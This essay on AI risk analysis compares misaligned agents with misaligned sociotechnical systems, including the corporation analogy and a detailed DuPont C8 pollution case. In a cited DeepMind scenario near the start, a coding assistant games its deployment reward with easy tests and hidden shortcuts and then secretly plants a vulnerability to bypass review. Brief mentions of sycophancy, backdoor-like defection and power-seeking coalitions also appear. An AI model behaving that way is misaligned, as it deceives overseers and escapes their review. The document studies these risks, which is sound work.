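# Misaligned agents or misaligned systems: what AI risk analysis should examine

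## What it means to locate AI risk in an agent or in a system

AI risk analysis is the study of how artificial intelligence could cause serious harm and how people could prevent it. Many analysts examine the AI itself, including what it can do, what its training rewarded, and whether it pursues goals its makers didn't intend. Others examine the firms, markets and public institutions that use AI, and argue that these can cause harm even when every person and machine in them behaves as intended. The unit of analysis is the thing whose behaviour an analysis tries to explain and change. The choice matters in practice because retraining a model does little to correct a firm's bad incentives, and changing those incentives may not fix a flaw in the model.

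The same events can be described in two ways, as a hypothetical coding assistant shows. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), describes a case in which developers train an AI to write software from plain-language requests. Human programmers review each pull request (a proposed change to the shared code), and the AI's reward depends on how many of its pull requests are deployed. It learns the goal of getting pull requests deployed rather than writing good code. It writes mediocre tests that its own work passes easily, and it takes shortcuts where reviewers are unlikely to notice. The developers grow confident, give it more permissions and watch it less. The AI then secretly adds a vulnerability that lets it deploy code without review. In this description, the AI's wrong goal caused the damage, and the remedy is to train a better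 AI or guard this one more closely.

The scenario can also be told without the AI's goal. In one such version, managers wanted output they could count, and deployed pull requests are easy to count, whereas the faults in bad code may take months to surface. The reviewers had targets of their own and approved whatever passed the tests, and the managers took the rising count as a reason to cut review. A human contractor on the same terms might well have drifted the same way, though probably with less skill at hiding it. The damage here came from the reward scheme and the review process, and a different AI would have worked under the same ones. Shah and colleagues tell only the version with the wrong goal, but their scenario is consistent with both.

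### Agents, systems and optimizers

An agent is a system whose behaviour an observer can predict well by treating it as choosing actions to reach a goal, and which would choose differently if its actions had different effects. The coding assistant is an agent in this sense because it would stop taking shortcuts if they stopped getting its changes deployed. It is harder to determine whether a group counts as one agent, and researchers have proposed a formal criterion for this. A principal is the person or body on whose behalf an agent acts. Single-single alignment means that one AI system does what its one principal wants. A misaligned agent pursues something its principal does not want.

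A sociotechnical system consists of people, organizations, rules, incentives and machines whose joint behaviour produces an outcome. It is misaligned if it persistently produces outcomes against the interests of the people it affects, whether or not any participant wants those outcomes. This standard differs from the one for an agent, which is misaligned if it fails its principal, because the people a system affects may be nobody's principal. For example, software that schedules lorries can serve a haulage firm perfectly while the traffic keeps nearby residents awake.

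An optimizer is a process that keeps pushing some quantity up or down, whether or not it represents that quantity as a goal. Price competition pushes costs down across an industry, although no seller aims to lower costs across the industry. AI training is also an optimizer. It adjusts the model step by step towards higher reward, and the resulting model may or may not be an agent. Showing that a market optimizes something therefore does not show that it is an agent, because one would also have to show that it changes what it does when its actions have different effects.

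The coding assistant went wrong through a proxy, a quantity that people measure because they cannot easily measure what they care about. An option's proxy score is its true value plus an error. Choosing the option with the highest score therefore selects partly for value and partly for a large error, and the expected error in the chosen option grows with the number of options searched. A strong optimizer also finds options that raise only the error, such as easy tests. Shah and colleagues give another example, sycophancy, which is the tendency of AI assistants to tell users what they want to hear. Raters may prefer answers that match their own views, and training on their ratings then teaches the assistant to agree. In one experiment that Shah and colleagues cite, a model's verdict on an argument matched the user's stated opinion 80% of the time. A bonus for each deployed pull request could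 have the same effect on a human team, so finding a bad proxy does not settle whether to blame an agent or a system.

### From Wiener to a structural perspective

The idea that an organization is a kind of machine is older than the field of AI. The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In the late 1940s Père Dubarle, a Dominican friar, reviewed Wiener's book on it in *Le Monde* and imagined a machine that would govern a state. Wiener replied in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) that such a machine was far too crude to take control by itself. He feared that some people would use it to control the rest, or that political leaders would govern by techniques as indifferent to human possibility as if a machine had devised them.

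Wiener wrote that a machine that cannot learn will be completely literal-minded. He compared it to the monkey's paw in W. W. Jacobs's story, in which a father wishes for a hundred pounds and receives them as consolation for his son's death at the factory. He compared a machine that can learn to a genie from a bottle, because its decisions need not match those its owner would have made. Wiener applied both warnings to bureaus, laboratories, armies and corporations, which he called "machines of flesh and blood". He thought that people an organization uses as cogs in a machine really are cogs in it, and that a badly chosen request is as dangerous when made to a ministry as to a computer. Later writers built on this likeness when they compared corporations to misaligned AI. Wiener supported it with stories and gave no way to tell how far it holds.

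By 2019 the policy debate had settled on a narrower scheme that sorted AI risks into misuse, where people use AI unethically, and accidents, where AI behaves in unintended ways. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories direct attention to the last step in a causal chain, the person who misused the technology or the system that failed. They proposed adding a structural perspective, which covers how a technology changes the environment and incentives in which people act, and how those incentives in turn shape decisions about the technology. Their historical example is the European railway network before the First World War, where the trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. Interlocking timetables required fast, all-or-nothing mobilization, and on one prominent reading, which historians still dispute, this helped bring on a war that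 grew largely out of defensive decisions.

AI could affect nuclear deterrence in a similar way. If better data processing let one state track another's missiles and submarines, the second state might doubt that it could retaliate after a first strike. It would then feel pressure to escalate early in a crisis, which could lead to a war fought without any AI.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe used a real case to show how incentives influence machines. In early 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a person. Commentators first blamed "incredibly brittle" vision systems. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency braking system to prevent the crash, but that engineers had switched the system off. The engineers feared that over-sensitive braking would make the car look worse than its competitors, and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly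 thinking of closing the unit.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish the perspectives by asking whether a change in one agent's behaviour would have made harm much less likely. Explanations based on misuse or accident identify an agent whose behaviour would have made that difference. The structural perspective assumes that in many situations the level of risk would stay about the same. They compare an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set off the slide. The Uber crash fits the structural perspective badly as a single event, because the victim would probably have lived if the engineers had left the brake enabled. The structural claim is plausible only for the wider risk, since other engineers under the same pressure might have made the same trade-off elsewhere.

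The phrase "structural risk" is also ambiguous. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use it for a perspective that can be applied to any risk, including a plain accident or a crime. In that sense, it is meaningless to ask what share of AI risk is structural, and one can only ask how much of a given risk a change in incentives would remove. Other writers treat structural risks as a separate class alongside misuse and accidents. The phrase is still useful for risks that arise from incentives and interactions rather than from one actor's malice or one system's malfunction, as long as nobody expects the class to have sharp boundaries. The Uber crash, for example, resulted from a technical failure, a person's decision and commercial pressure.

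### The unit in current practice

Dafoe is also among the many co-authors of the DeepMind paper of 2025, in which structure has become one of four risk areas.

| Risk area | What happens | What drives it |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user instructs the AI to cause harm, against the developer's intent | The user is an adversary |
| Misalignment | The AI knowingly causes harm, against the developer's intent | The AI is an adversary |
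| Mistakes | The AI causes harm without realizing it | The real world is complex |
| Structural risks | Interactions among people, organizations or AI systems cause harm, with no single agent at fault | Incentives, culture and the like |

Shah and colleagues concentrate on misuse and misalignment. They leave out mistakes because they expect ordinary testing and safety engineering to make severe ones rare. They also leave out structural risks, which they define as harms that no change to one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would have prevented. They reason that each structural risk may need its own remedy and that the remedies often require new norms or institutions. An AI developer cannot supply those alone, but this does not imply that the danger is small. The risks they set aside include a gradual loss of human control over politics and the economy,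 and most failures of "multi-multi" alignment, where many AI systems serve many principals. Andrew Critch has studied this setting by looking for processes that reach the same outcome whichever agents carry them out.

Their strongest argument for studying the model by itself rests on a distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic reasons for a harmful output. Intrinsic reasons lie in the AI system or its training process, where someone could in principle find them, while extrinsic reasons lie in the environment. For example, if an AI jokes about death to a user without being told that the user is at a funeral, the reason is extrinsic and the joke is a mistake. Misalignment covers only harm that comes from intrinsic reasons the designers would not endorse. Examining the model is therefore enough to detect misalignment on a given input, but detecting misuse, mistakes and structural risks requires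 examining where and how people deploy it.

The inference is sound, but it depends mostly on the definition. Shah and colleagues list a reward for deployed pull requests, even those with subtle faults, among the intrinsic reasons for the coding assistant's behaviour. Someone chose that reward, perhaps under a deadline, and the choice is easily overlooked once the reward counts as a property of the model. An analyst who stops there will know what to retrain but not why the next team is likely to pick a similar reward. The DeepMind group does, however, call technical solutions only half of the picture and warn that competitive pressure could start a race to the bottom on safety.

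The EU AI Act of 2024 also starts from the model. It defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models, with a significant effect on the Union market because of the models' reach or because of harm to such things as public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm may extend across society, but the definition traces it to what a model can do. According to Recital 111, in the European Commission's text, systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities", and the amount of computation used for training is one approximation of capability. The recital also lets officials consider how many people use a model and what tools it can access, so they can take some account of its surroundings.

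The word "system" can mislead here because its legal definition leaves out the people around the technology. In the European Commission's text of Article 3, an AI system is "a machine-based system" that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a code for providers of general-purpose AI, limits its safety chapter to providers of models with systemic risk "and not AI systems", so the chapter does not directly cover the finished product, still less the office that uses it. This limit appears under a principle of contextual risk assessment, so it is very unlikely to mean that providers can ignore context. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, lists the four risks that providers must always assess under the code: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control;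 cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Each is something a model might do or help somebody do. Providers must also look for other systemic risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which could include structural risks.

### Two proposals for a different unit

Deirdre Mulligan, Nik Marda and Victor Zhenyi Wang think this approach starts in the wrong place. Their essay *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies*, published by the Knight Institute at Columbia University, separates hazards (the possibility of future harm) from harms that people suffer. They argue that harms may remain even if each company reduces the hazards in its own component, because harms come largely from the way components interact. They want analysts to begin with a harm, map the people, organizations and machines that jointly produce it, and then decide where to step in. They favour the use case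 as the unit of analysis, meaning one specific use of AI in its setting, which US federal agencies already have to assess. They also point to the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires the largest online platforms to assess systemic risks arising from the design of their services or from how people use them. The EU's AI Act instead applies the term "systemic risk" to models.

To show how components jointly produce a harm, they cite Hurricane Katrina, which killed nearly 1,400 people. The authorities treated the broken levee as the hazard and built a $14.5 billion flood control system, although weakened public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the deaths. The example is persuasive about causes but less useful as a guide to action, because a levee may still be the best place to spend the money even when a flood has many causes. The Knight Institute essay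 acknowledges a similar point about AI, where some changes to models or their training data look useful against particular harms, such as child sexual abuse material. Analysis by use case is also hard to apply to a model that is dangerous before anyone has put it to use, as the coding assistant might be inside the company that trains it.

Richard Ngo, who had worked on the question at OpenAI, criticises a different distinction, the one between misuse and misalignment. In his talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, he observes that as AI systems become agents, misusing one will mostly mean telling it to do something by itself, and from then on its behaviour will look much the same as if it had acted on its own initiative. The technical defences also overlap. Monitoring an AI for bad behaviour takes much the same tools as monitoring its users. An AI waiting for a chance to change sides poses a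 similar problem to a hidden backdoor, because in both cases a rare input triggers a radical change. In governance, Ngo argues, the important question is which actor is involved. The risk of terrorists with bioweapons is a reason against releasing models openly, but the risk of states with bioweapons may be a reason for it, because states will have the AI anyway and open models help the defence.

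Ngo would replace it with the "misaligned coalition", a group of humans and AIs that attempts to grab power in illegitimate ways. Most of the time, he says, nobody needs to know whether the humans or the AIs are in charge of it. This helps an investigator who faces a mixed group and cannot tell who leads it. But a coalition that attempts something is still an agent, and the concept leaves out cases like that of the Uber engineers, who were not trying to grab power. Merging causes can also hide differences that matter for prevention. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) separate autonomous misalignment, harmful human use, organizational failure and competitive deployment because these need not share causes or call for the same safeguards. They note that misuse may begin with a system that works exactly as intended. In that case, there is no fault in the system's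 goals to correct.

### The replacement test

None of these schemes provides a way to compare a polluting factory with a hacking AI. For that comparison, this reference uses its own replacement test, which consists of two questions. Does the harm remain if every AI does what its principal wants? Does it remain if the AI stays the same but the surrounding rules and incentives change? The test draws on Zwetsloot and Dafoe, but they vary the behaviour of one agent. The first question varies every AI at once, so a harm that remains is harder to attribute to a faulty AI.

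The agent is the better unit of analysis when aligning it would remove the harm and reforming its surroundings would not. The system is the better unit in the reverse case. Often either change alone would remove the harm, and the choice then depends on cost and on who is able to act. If neither change alone would remove the harm, it may have two causes, each sufficient to produce it, or a cause elsewhere.

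The test holds the AI the same, so applying it to the Uber crash requires deciding what counts as part of the AI. If the AI is the driving software, and the settings that engineers choose are part of its surroundings, then a company under less pressure leaves the emergency brake on and the car probably stops. If the disabled brake is part of the AI, it stays disabled in the test however the incentives change. The first reading is more useful, because people chose the setting for reasons unrelated to what the software had learned, but it is a stipulation.

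The greater weakness is the phrase "what its principal wants". Nobody at Uber wanted a death. If the company's wishes include everything it would have asked for with hindsight, the car was misaligned, and so is every machine that contributes to a harm its owner regrets. The father in Wiener's story asked for a hundred pounds and got them, and whether the paw disobeyed him depends on whether his wish included his son's safety. The DeepMind definition has the same problem because it depends on which reasons the designers *would* not endorse. An analyst therefore has to identify the principal and establish what it wanted before looking at the outcome, using instructions, specifications, contracts or policies that date from before the harm. By that test, the Uber car did what its engineers had set it to do, so alignment in this sense would not have prevented the crash. Where a principal left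 only vague instructions, or its members wanted different things, the question of alignment may have no firm answer.

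## Corporations as misaligned optimizers: the analogy and the DuPont case

In the 2010s several writers took up Wiener's comparison between organizations and badly instructed machines. They argued that corporations already pursue badly chosen goals at humanity's expense, in reply to people who feared that a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, would do so.

Tim Maly published an early version of the analogy, *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations*, on his blog Quiet Babylon in 2013. He imagined an AI that humans reward by pressing a button. The AI behaves well until it has enough power to kill everyone and arrange for faster pressing, because its goal was close to helping people but not identical to it. Maly thought that a market of profit-seeking firms fitted this description. He argued that for a long time firms raised their profits by inventing things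 and improving customers' lives, so profit was a fair proxy for welfare. Then they became powerful enough to reshape their surroundings instead, including American politics. Maly added that he had put the argument together hastily, and that histories of racism and colonialism make it hard to defend any claim about how much the pursuit of profit once benefited people. If firms did comparable harm from the start, their history does not resemble that of an AI that behaves well until it becomes powerful.

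Two science-fiction writers made the comparison better known in December 2017. In his keynote *Dude you broke the Future*, at a computer congress in Leipzig, Charles Stross described corporations as "slow AIs", according to the summary by Boing Boing (2017). He regards them as machines built to optimize for one kind of growth, regardless of the moral consequences. On this view, technology billionaires who fear a runaway AI are projecting onto computers their fears about businesses that they only nominally control. Ted Chiang argued much the same that month in an essay for BuzzFeed News. He discussed Elon Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and destroys civilization to make room for more strawberry fields, and wrote that technology companies already behave just as single-mindedly. Chiang thought that both the AI and the companies lack insight, by which he meant the ability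 to step back and ask whether a goal is worth pursuing. A company's employees have that ability, but their jobs seldom require it.

O'Reilly (2023), in *The Alignment Problem Is Not New*, explains why executives and boards so often fail to correct the companies they are supposed to restrain. Companies pay them in stock options, so they have the same reward function as the company itself. One of his examples is Purdue Pharma, which marketed the opioid OxyContin as non-addictive and lobbied regulators to limit the warnings planned for doctors.

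### Two conclusions from one comparison

People have used the comparison to support two different conclusions, and readers drew both from Stross's talk. In Boing Boing's summary, the fear of AI is a misplaced fear of business, which suggests that AI itself poses little new danger. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a note from an economic research centre in Washington, reports that Stross would leave worries about an AI "Singularity" to sociologists, psychologists and theologians, but it recommends that economists and technologists treat corporations as a template for thinking about the AI to come. On that reading, the record of companies is a reason to expect trouble from AI. O'Reilly argues that if companies escape control even with humans in the loop, governments should not wait for more powerful AI before they regulate it. He wants governments to register AI models above a certain level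 of power and to require audits and regular disclosure, and he wants researchers to find ways of training AI to satisfy several goals instead of maximizing one.

An analogy alone supports neither conclusion. In a January 2018 reply to Chiang on his blog, Scott Alexander objected that neither a parallel with capitalism nor a diagnosis of the people who worry about very smart computers settles whether such computers would be dangerous. *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in Arbital's online reference work on AI alignment, criticizes two reassuring versions of the argument. The first, that superintelligence would be no more dangerous than corporations, assumes that a thing with a precedent must be harmless. The second, that corporations are "the real danger", changes the subject unless someone has already shown that superintelligence is harmless or very improbable.

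The alarming conclusion, that AI risk is real because we have already seen something like it in companies, also has a gap. It holds only if whatever made the companies harmful would be present in an AI too. To judge that, we need to know why a particular company did harm. The chemical manufacturer DuPont is a useful case because few companies have had as much of their internal paperwork exposed.

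### What DuPont knew about C8

From 1951 to 2013, DuPont used perfluorooctanoic acid (PFOA), which its staff called C8, to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. The chemical does not break down in the environment and accumulates in human blood. By 2003, the plant had released more than 1.7 million pounds of it through smokestacks, into landfills and into the Ohio River. In 2012, an independent panel of scientists linked the emissions to six conditions, including kidney cancer, testicular cancer and thyroid disease. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) uses thousands of internal documents disclosed in lawsuits to reconstruct what people at the company knew and what the pollution was worth to it.

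By the early 1960s DuPont's chief toxicologist had found that C8 enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. In 1979 the company's own laboratory reported that it killed dogs. Two years later the supplier, 3M, told DuPont of a study in which rat fetuses developed eye and nostril defects after their mothers were exposed to C8. DuPont then monitored the babies of seven pregnant workers, and two had birth defects of the eyes and nostrils. The company moved its female workers out of the unit but did not tell the authorities or the neighbours. In 1984 it had employees quietly collect tap water from their homes and from public fountains, and some samples contained C8.

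That May, the heads of nine business units met at headquarters with the chief toxicologist and legal and scientific staff. They could stop using C8, continue and pay for abatement, or continue without abatement. They understood that the medical and legal departments favoured stopping, but they feared for a very profitable business. DuPont chose the last option and went on to more than double its production.

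### The sums behind the decision

Shapira and Zingales compare the options with the standard economic model of deterrence. A company that cares only about shareholder value will pollute if

B > π(L + R)

where B is the benefit of polluting, π the probability that somebody detects and punishes it, L the legal cost in that event and R the loss of future business through a damaged reputation. They convert every sum to its 1984 value, because a payment that is decades away weighs much less in a decision than one due tomorrow.

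Shapira and Zingales calculate the benefit from the managers' own estimate that replacing C8 would put $100–200 million of annual profit at risk. They assume that this profit grows with expected inflation, at 4.2% a year, and lasts until 2013. They discount it at 17.1%, which combines the interest rate on US Treasury bills with a premium for business risk. The profit is then worth between $760 million and $1.5 billion in 1984, and they take $1.1 billion as the average.

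Abatement was cheap by comparison. According to a memo from the 1984 meeting, an incineration device would cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run. At a real discount rate of 5.6% (the Treasury-bill rate of 9.8% minus inflation), the present value of these costs is $18.8 million. That is about what you get by assuming the incinerator runs forever ($1 million + $1 million/0.056). If it had run only until 2013, the total would be nearer $15 million, which makes DuPont's choice look slightly worse.

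The estimate of harm covers only the 70,000 people in the six nearest water districts and only the six conditions, and it uses the low end of the scientists' ranges. It still comes to 21 additional cases of kidney cancer and 140 of thyroid disease a year. Medical costs and lost lives, valued at $3.6 million a life in 1984 money, total $369 million, about twenty times the cost of abatement. That total excludes all environmental damage.

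The sanctions came late. In 2005 DuPont settled a class action over drinking water for a reported $107 million and committed around $350 million more to health research and medical monitoring. That year it also paid the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) $16.5 million for failing to disclose information. In 2017 it settled some 3,500 individual lawsuits for $670.7 million. Discounted at 9.8% a year, payments shrink by a factor of 7.1 over the 21 years from 1984 to 2005 and by a factor of 21.9 over the 33 years to 2017, so the 2005 payments are worth about $66 million in 1984 money and the 2017 settlement about $31 million. The total is roughly $97 million, which Shapira and Zingales round to $100 million. In their introduction, they reach the same figure by a shortcut that does not work, because $1 billion paid in 2017 would be worth only about $46 million at this rate.

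With the reputational loss R set to zero for the moment, the options compare as follows, in millions of 1984 dollars.

| Option in 1984 | Value to DuPont | Value to society |
|---|---|---|
| Stop using C8 | 0 | 0 |
| Continue with abatement | 1,100 − 19 = 1,081 | 1,100 − 19 = 1,081 |
| Continue without abatement | 1,100 − 100π | 1,100 − 369 = 731 |

The right-hand column counts DuPont's profit as the whole social benefit of Teflon and treats fines as transfers. It also rests on the assumption that the incinerator would have prevented the harm. On these assumptions, abatement is best for society. It is best for DuPont only if 100π is more than 19, that is, if the chance of punishment exceeds 19%. Even certain punishment would not have made it worthwhile for DuPont to give up C8, because a sanction of $100 million is small next to profits of $1.1 billion.

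Much of this depends on how late DuPont paid. If it had paid the same sums ten years after the meeting, they would have been worth about $450 million in 1984, and a 4% chance of punishment would have justified the incinerator.

The weakest number is the probability of punishment. Shapira and Zingales argue that it was below 19% because DuPont's punishment required four unlikely events. A lawyer who normally defended chemical companies took the victims' side. Company insiders wrote candid emails before they understood that a court could order their release. West Virginia's highest court had just recognized a right to medical monitoring for people exposed to a hazard. And the plaintiffs' lawyers put settlement money into a study of about 65,000 people, paying each participant $400. If each event had a 50% chance and they were independent, the joint probability would be 6.25%. But this is the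 probability of only one route to punishment, and DuPont could have been caught by another. Some of the four events also affected how much the company paid more than whether anyone found out. It is plausible that executives could reasonably have put the risk below 19%, but multiplying the odds of these four events does not establish it.

It is also unclear how large a sanction the executives expected. An internal document described C8 as the company's "number one legal issue", which Shapira and Zingales take as a sign that insiders foresaw heavy liability. But they date the phrase to the 1980s in one place and to the early 1990s in another, and only the earlier date would bear directly on the 1984 decision.

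The sums also don't show that anyone at the meeting did them. Shapira and Zingales say the documents contain no clear evidence of a conscious decision to harm people. The 1984 memo recorded a consensus that long-term exposure at low levels was not a health hazard, but it omitted key findings that others in the company had. In 1991 DuPont scientists asked for money to study the effects of exposure, and executives decided to "do the study after we are sued." A company can reach the profitable answer without calculating it, by paying for some kinds of knowledge and not others. That is enough to make it an optimizer in the sense used here, but it doesn't prove that DuPont was an agent with profit as its goal.

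### Why liability, regulation and reputation all failed

Societies use several controls on companies partly because each has different weaknesses. If regulators are too close to an industry, the people it harms can still sue, and if the courts are slow, customers may leave before they rule. Shapira and Zingales found that in the DuPont case all three controls depended on information that DuPont held.

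People cannot sue over harm they do not know about. DuPont's neighbours had never heard of C8, and the company took care to keep it that way. A company lawyer held workshops for employees on what not to write down about it. In 1994, executives received numbered copies of a memo on its effects and had to return them for shredding. The Tennants, a farming family, finally sued because their cattle died after drinking from a creek near a DuPont landfill. Shapira and Zingales suspect that if the company had lined the landfill, or put less into it, the public might still not know about C8.

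Regulators relied on DuPont to report on itself. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which DuPont helped to shape, exempted chemicals already in use from testing unless the EPA had evidence of a substantial risk. DuPont had that evidence for C8 in its own files. The company reported the chemical under several names, which made the reports harder to connect. When tests near the plant found C8 levels above DuPont's own safety guideline of one part per billion, the company raised the guideline to 150 parts per billion. The state regulator who signed an early agreement with DuPont later joined the consultancy that DuPont hired to carry it out. This need not have involved a bribe, since a chemist who works for the state in that part of West Virginia may have only one other likely employer.

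The threat of reputational damage failed to restrain DuPont mainly because such damage falls on people who are still in their posts when the facts come out. Of the 29 directors who sat on DuPont's board in 1984, 19 had died or retired by the time the national press took an interest in 2003. Shapira and Zingales found no article that connected any of the 29 with the pollution. The local press depended on DuPont's advertising and attacked the plaintiffs, while fellow townspeople shunned the Tennants at church. Shortly before it lost the first of the individual trials, DuPont moved the business involved into a new company, Chemours, and from then on referred journalists to that company.

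Because the controls shared a weakness, Shapira and Zingales doubt that bigger fines would help much. A bigger fine gives a company more reason to hide what it knows. They propose rewards for insiders who report pollution, stricter duties on directors to find out what their staff know, and interest on damages that runs from the time of the misconduct, which would remove most of the gain from delay.

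No AI was involved, so the first question of the replacement test does not apply. For the second, it is fairly clear that the incinerator would have been the profitable choice if punishment had been quicker or more likely, even with the same chemical and the same managers. The model is based on the assumption that managers respond to such changes, and their stock options gave them a reason to.

The case also shows that calling a corporation misaligned is ambiguous. If DuPont's principals were shareholders who wanted money, the company may well have done what they wanted, and O'Reilly's complaint about stock options is that they align managers too closely with shareholders. The people who drank the water were nobody's principals. On these figures, DuPont was not a misaligned agent of its owners, but it was part of a misaligned system that included its regulators, the courts and local newspapers.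 The strawberry-picking AI, by contrast, fails the people who gave it the task.

### What a company can do that a person cannot

Arbital compares companies with superintelligence one ability at a time. Companies are superhuman at work that many people can share, such as designing a passenger aircraft. On work that people cannot divide, a company does about as well as its best member. A firm of Microsoft's size that wanted to win at Go in 2010 could have entered its strongest player, but it would still have lost to the world champion. The chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against "the World". Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, explained in 2018 that a group rarely has a better idea than the best one any member thinks of, and the group must also recognize that idea.

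Companies share some dangerous abilities with the people in them. They can plan across many fields, understand their own position in the world, and model people well enough to deceive them, as DuPont's handling of regulators shows. But an outsider can often see a better strategy for a company, whereas Arbital does not expect humans to reliably improve on a superintelligence's choices. Companies also do little to improve their own thinking, since they can reorganize departments but cannot redesign their employees' brains.

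The largest differences are speed and copying. Hiring more people lets a company do more at once, but it does not shorten a chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the last. An AI could work through that chain faster on better hardware. It could also add copies of itself as more computing power became available, whereas a company has to recruit strangers and get them to understand each other. Arbital describes these copies as perfectly cooperative, but that is an assumption about future systems.

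The DuPont case suggests that slowness does less to make companies safe than it seems. DuPont took years over everything, but it only had to move faster than the people who might have stopped it, and it slowed them further by withholding information. A fast AI would reduce the secrecy required, because the faster a harm develops, the less an organization has to hide in order to finish before anyone responds.

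Arbital's other main point is that a company consists of people with lives of their own, who may refuse an order, fear prison or dislike their boss. An executive who had a competitor murdered would bear the legal risk personally, while the company took most of the benefit. Even a tobacco company's employees would presumably balk at a plan to turn everyone into paperclips, as an AI might in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's well-known example of a disastrous goal. Companies also face rivals, governments and trading partners that are as clever as they are.

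The DuPont case suggests that a corporation's dependence on human staff gives outsiders limited protection. Scores of DuPont's scientists, lawyers and managers knew about the effects of C8. Some objected inside the company, but none went to the authorities, although employees had collected the water samples from their own taps. One insider later said, "I wasn't about to go against the paycheck that supported my family." It was an employee at 3M who reported concerns to the regulator. 3M then announced that it would phase the chemical out, and its press release led the Tennants' lawyer, Robert Bilott, to suspect what had killed the cattle. The dependence on human staff did eventually expose the pollution, but more than fifteen years after the 1984 meeting. It protects better against plans that would destroy the staff themselves than against slow harm to people downriver, so the corporate analogy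 is stronger for slow harm.

### Whether companies pursue anything coherently

Everything the paperclip maximizer does serves one goal. Arbital doubts that companies are nearly so single-minded. Executives pass up profits for fear of personal liability, departments pull in different directions, and a company's overall strategy is often worse than one its chief executive could have devised alone. DuPont's behaviour fits this in part. Its medical and legal staff wanted to stop, but the business heads did not. Bilott questioned a chief executive under oath and concluded that the executive had apparently not known the damning facts at the time. The company was also careful about its workers' exposure but not about its neighbours'. However, a consistent profit-seeker might do the same, since workers are much better placed to connect an illness with the plant.

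In an informal survey in 2023, the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein asked some participants to rank a list of AI models, animals, people and organizations by intelligence. Others ranked the same list by coherence, meaning how well one could explain an entity's behaviour as the pursuit of a single consistent set of goals. Entries ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent, and he called the resulting view the hot mess theory of misalignment. The survey measured the impressions of a small group of acquaintances and colleagues, not the behaviour of the entities they ranked. People may also find more contradictions in a government or a celebrity than in a worm simply because they know more about what governments and celebrities do.

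Hägele and colleagues, with Sohl-Dickstein among them, measured something closer to behaviour in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026). They gave AI models the same task repeatedly and split the errors into two parts. Bias is the part that recurs in the same direction each time, as it would if the model were steadily pursuing the wrong goal. Variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. They define incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance:

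incoherence = variance / (bias + variance)

A value of 0 means the model always fails in the same way, and a value of 1 means its failures have no consistent direction. Across the tasks and models they examined, failures became more incoherent the longer a model spent reasoning and acting. The effect of model size varied by experiment, but in several settings larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones. They therefore expect capable AI to cause something like industrial accidents more often than to steadily pursue a wrong goal.

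This measure is a ratio, so a model can become more incoherent while making fewer errors of both kinds. It also covers only AI models on tasks with a defined right answer, not companies. Still, it weakens one of Arbital's contrasts. If real AI systems are as incoherent as organizations, the company is a better model of them than the paperclip maximizer. That is only moderately reassuring, because the harm from C8 required steady pressure on costs and a great many people who each left something undone, but not a coherent plan. Such a company counts as a single agent in a stricter sense only if it passes a formal test of how well modelling it as one agent predicts its behaviour.

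### When AI replaces the staff

The analogy compares companies with AI, but companies also build and use AI. O'Reilly expects the AI to inherit its owners' objectives. If it does, some of the differences that Arbital lists would no longer be reasons to fear AI more than companies, because companies would have those properties too. A company with AI staff could work faster than its regulators and expand without recruiting, and fewer of its decisions would depend on people who might refuse.

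To keep the results of the 1984 water samples quiet, DuPont needed silence from the employees who filled the bottles, the laboratory that tested them and the managers who read the report. A whistleblower reward of the kind Shapira and Zingales propose would have tempted each of them to come forward. Money would not tempt an AI in the same way, and an AI has no career that a scandal could end. Liability and reputation, two of the three controls that failed at DuPont, work partly through people's fear for themselves, so they would have less effect on an AI.

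The plaintiffs' class action survived DuPont's motions to dismiss it partly because a company lawyer had been careless in emails. AI systems might leave better records, since they can keep a complete log of what they read and did. Whether this helps depends on who controls the logs. DuPont taught its employees not to write things down. A company could set its AI to keep no record of sensitive work far more reliably than it could train a few thousand people to do the same.

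A company run entirely by AI raises further questions about markets as a whole, but even a partly automated DuPont would have been hard to correct by aligning its AI. An assistant that did what the business heads wanted would have estimated the incinerator's cost accurately and then helped them operate without it. If it had instead sent the test results to the EPA, it would have protected the neighbours. But unless DuPont had authorized such reports in advance, the assistant would have counted as misaligned under the definition of single-single alignment, because it had acted against its principal's wishes.

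## When a group can be modelled as one agent

DuPont's papers don't show whether the company was an agent pursuing profit or a collection of people whose separate choices had the same result. The same question arises when someone says that a country wants something or that a firm has a new strategy. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) propose that a group is a collective agent when a simpler model, which treats the whole group as one agent with a goal, correctly predicts how the group responds to interventions (deliberate changes to its circumstances). This criterion depends only on behaviour, so the group needs neither a leader nor a shared intention. Their main concern is AI safety, because several simple AI systems might together form an agent with goals that none of them has alone.

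### How to recognize a single agent

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) had already defined single agents in terms of interventions, as systems that would act differently if their actions had different effects. A rock that blocks a pipe is not an agent under this definition, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit does qualify, since it would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

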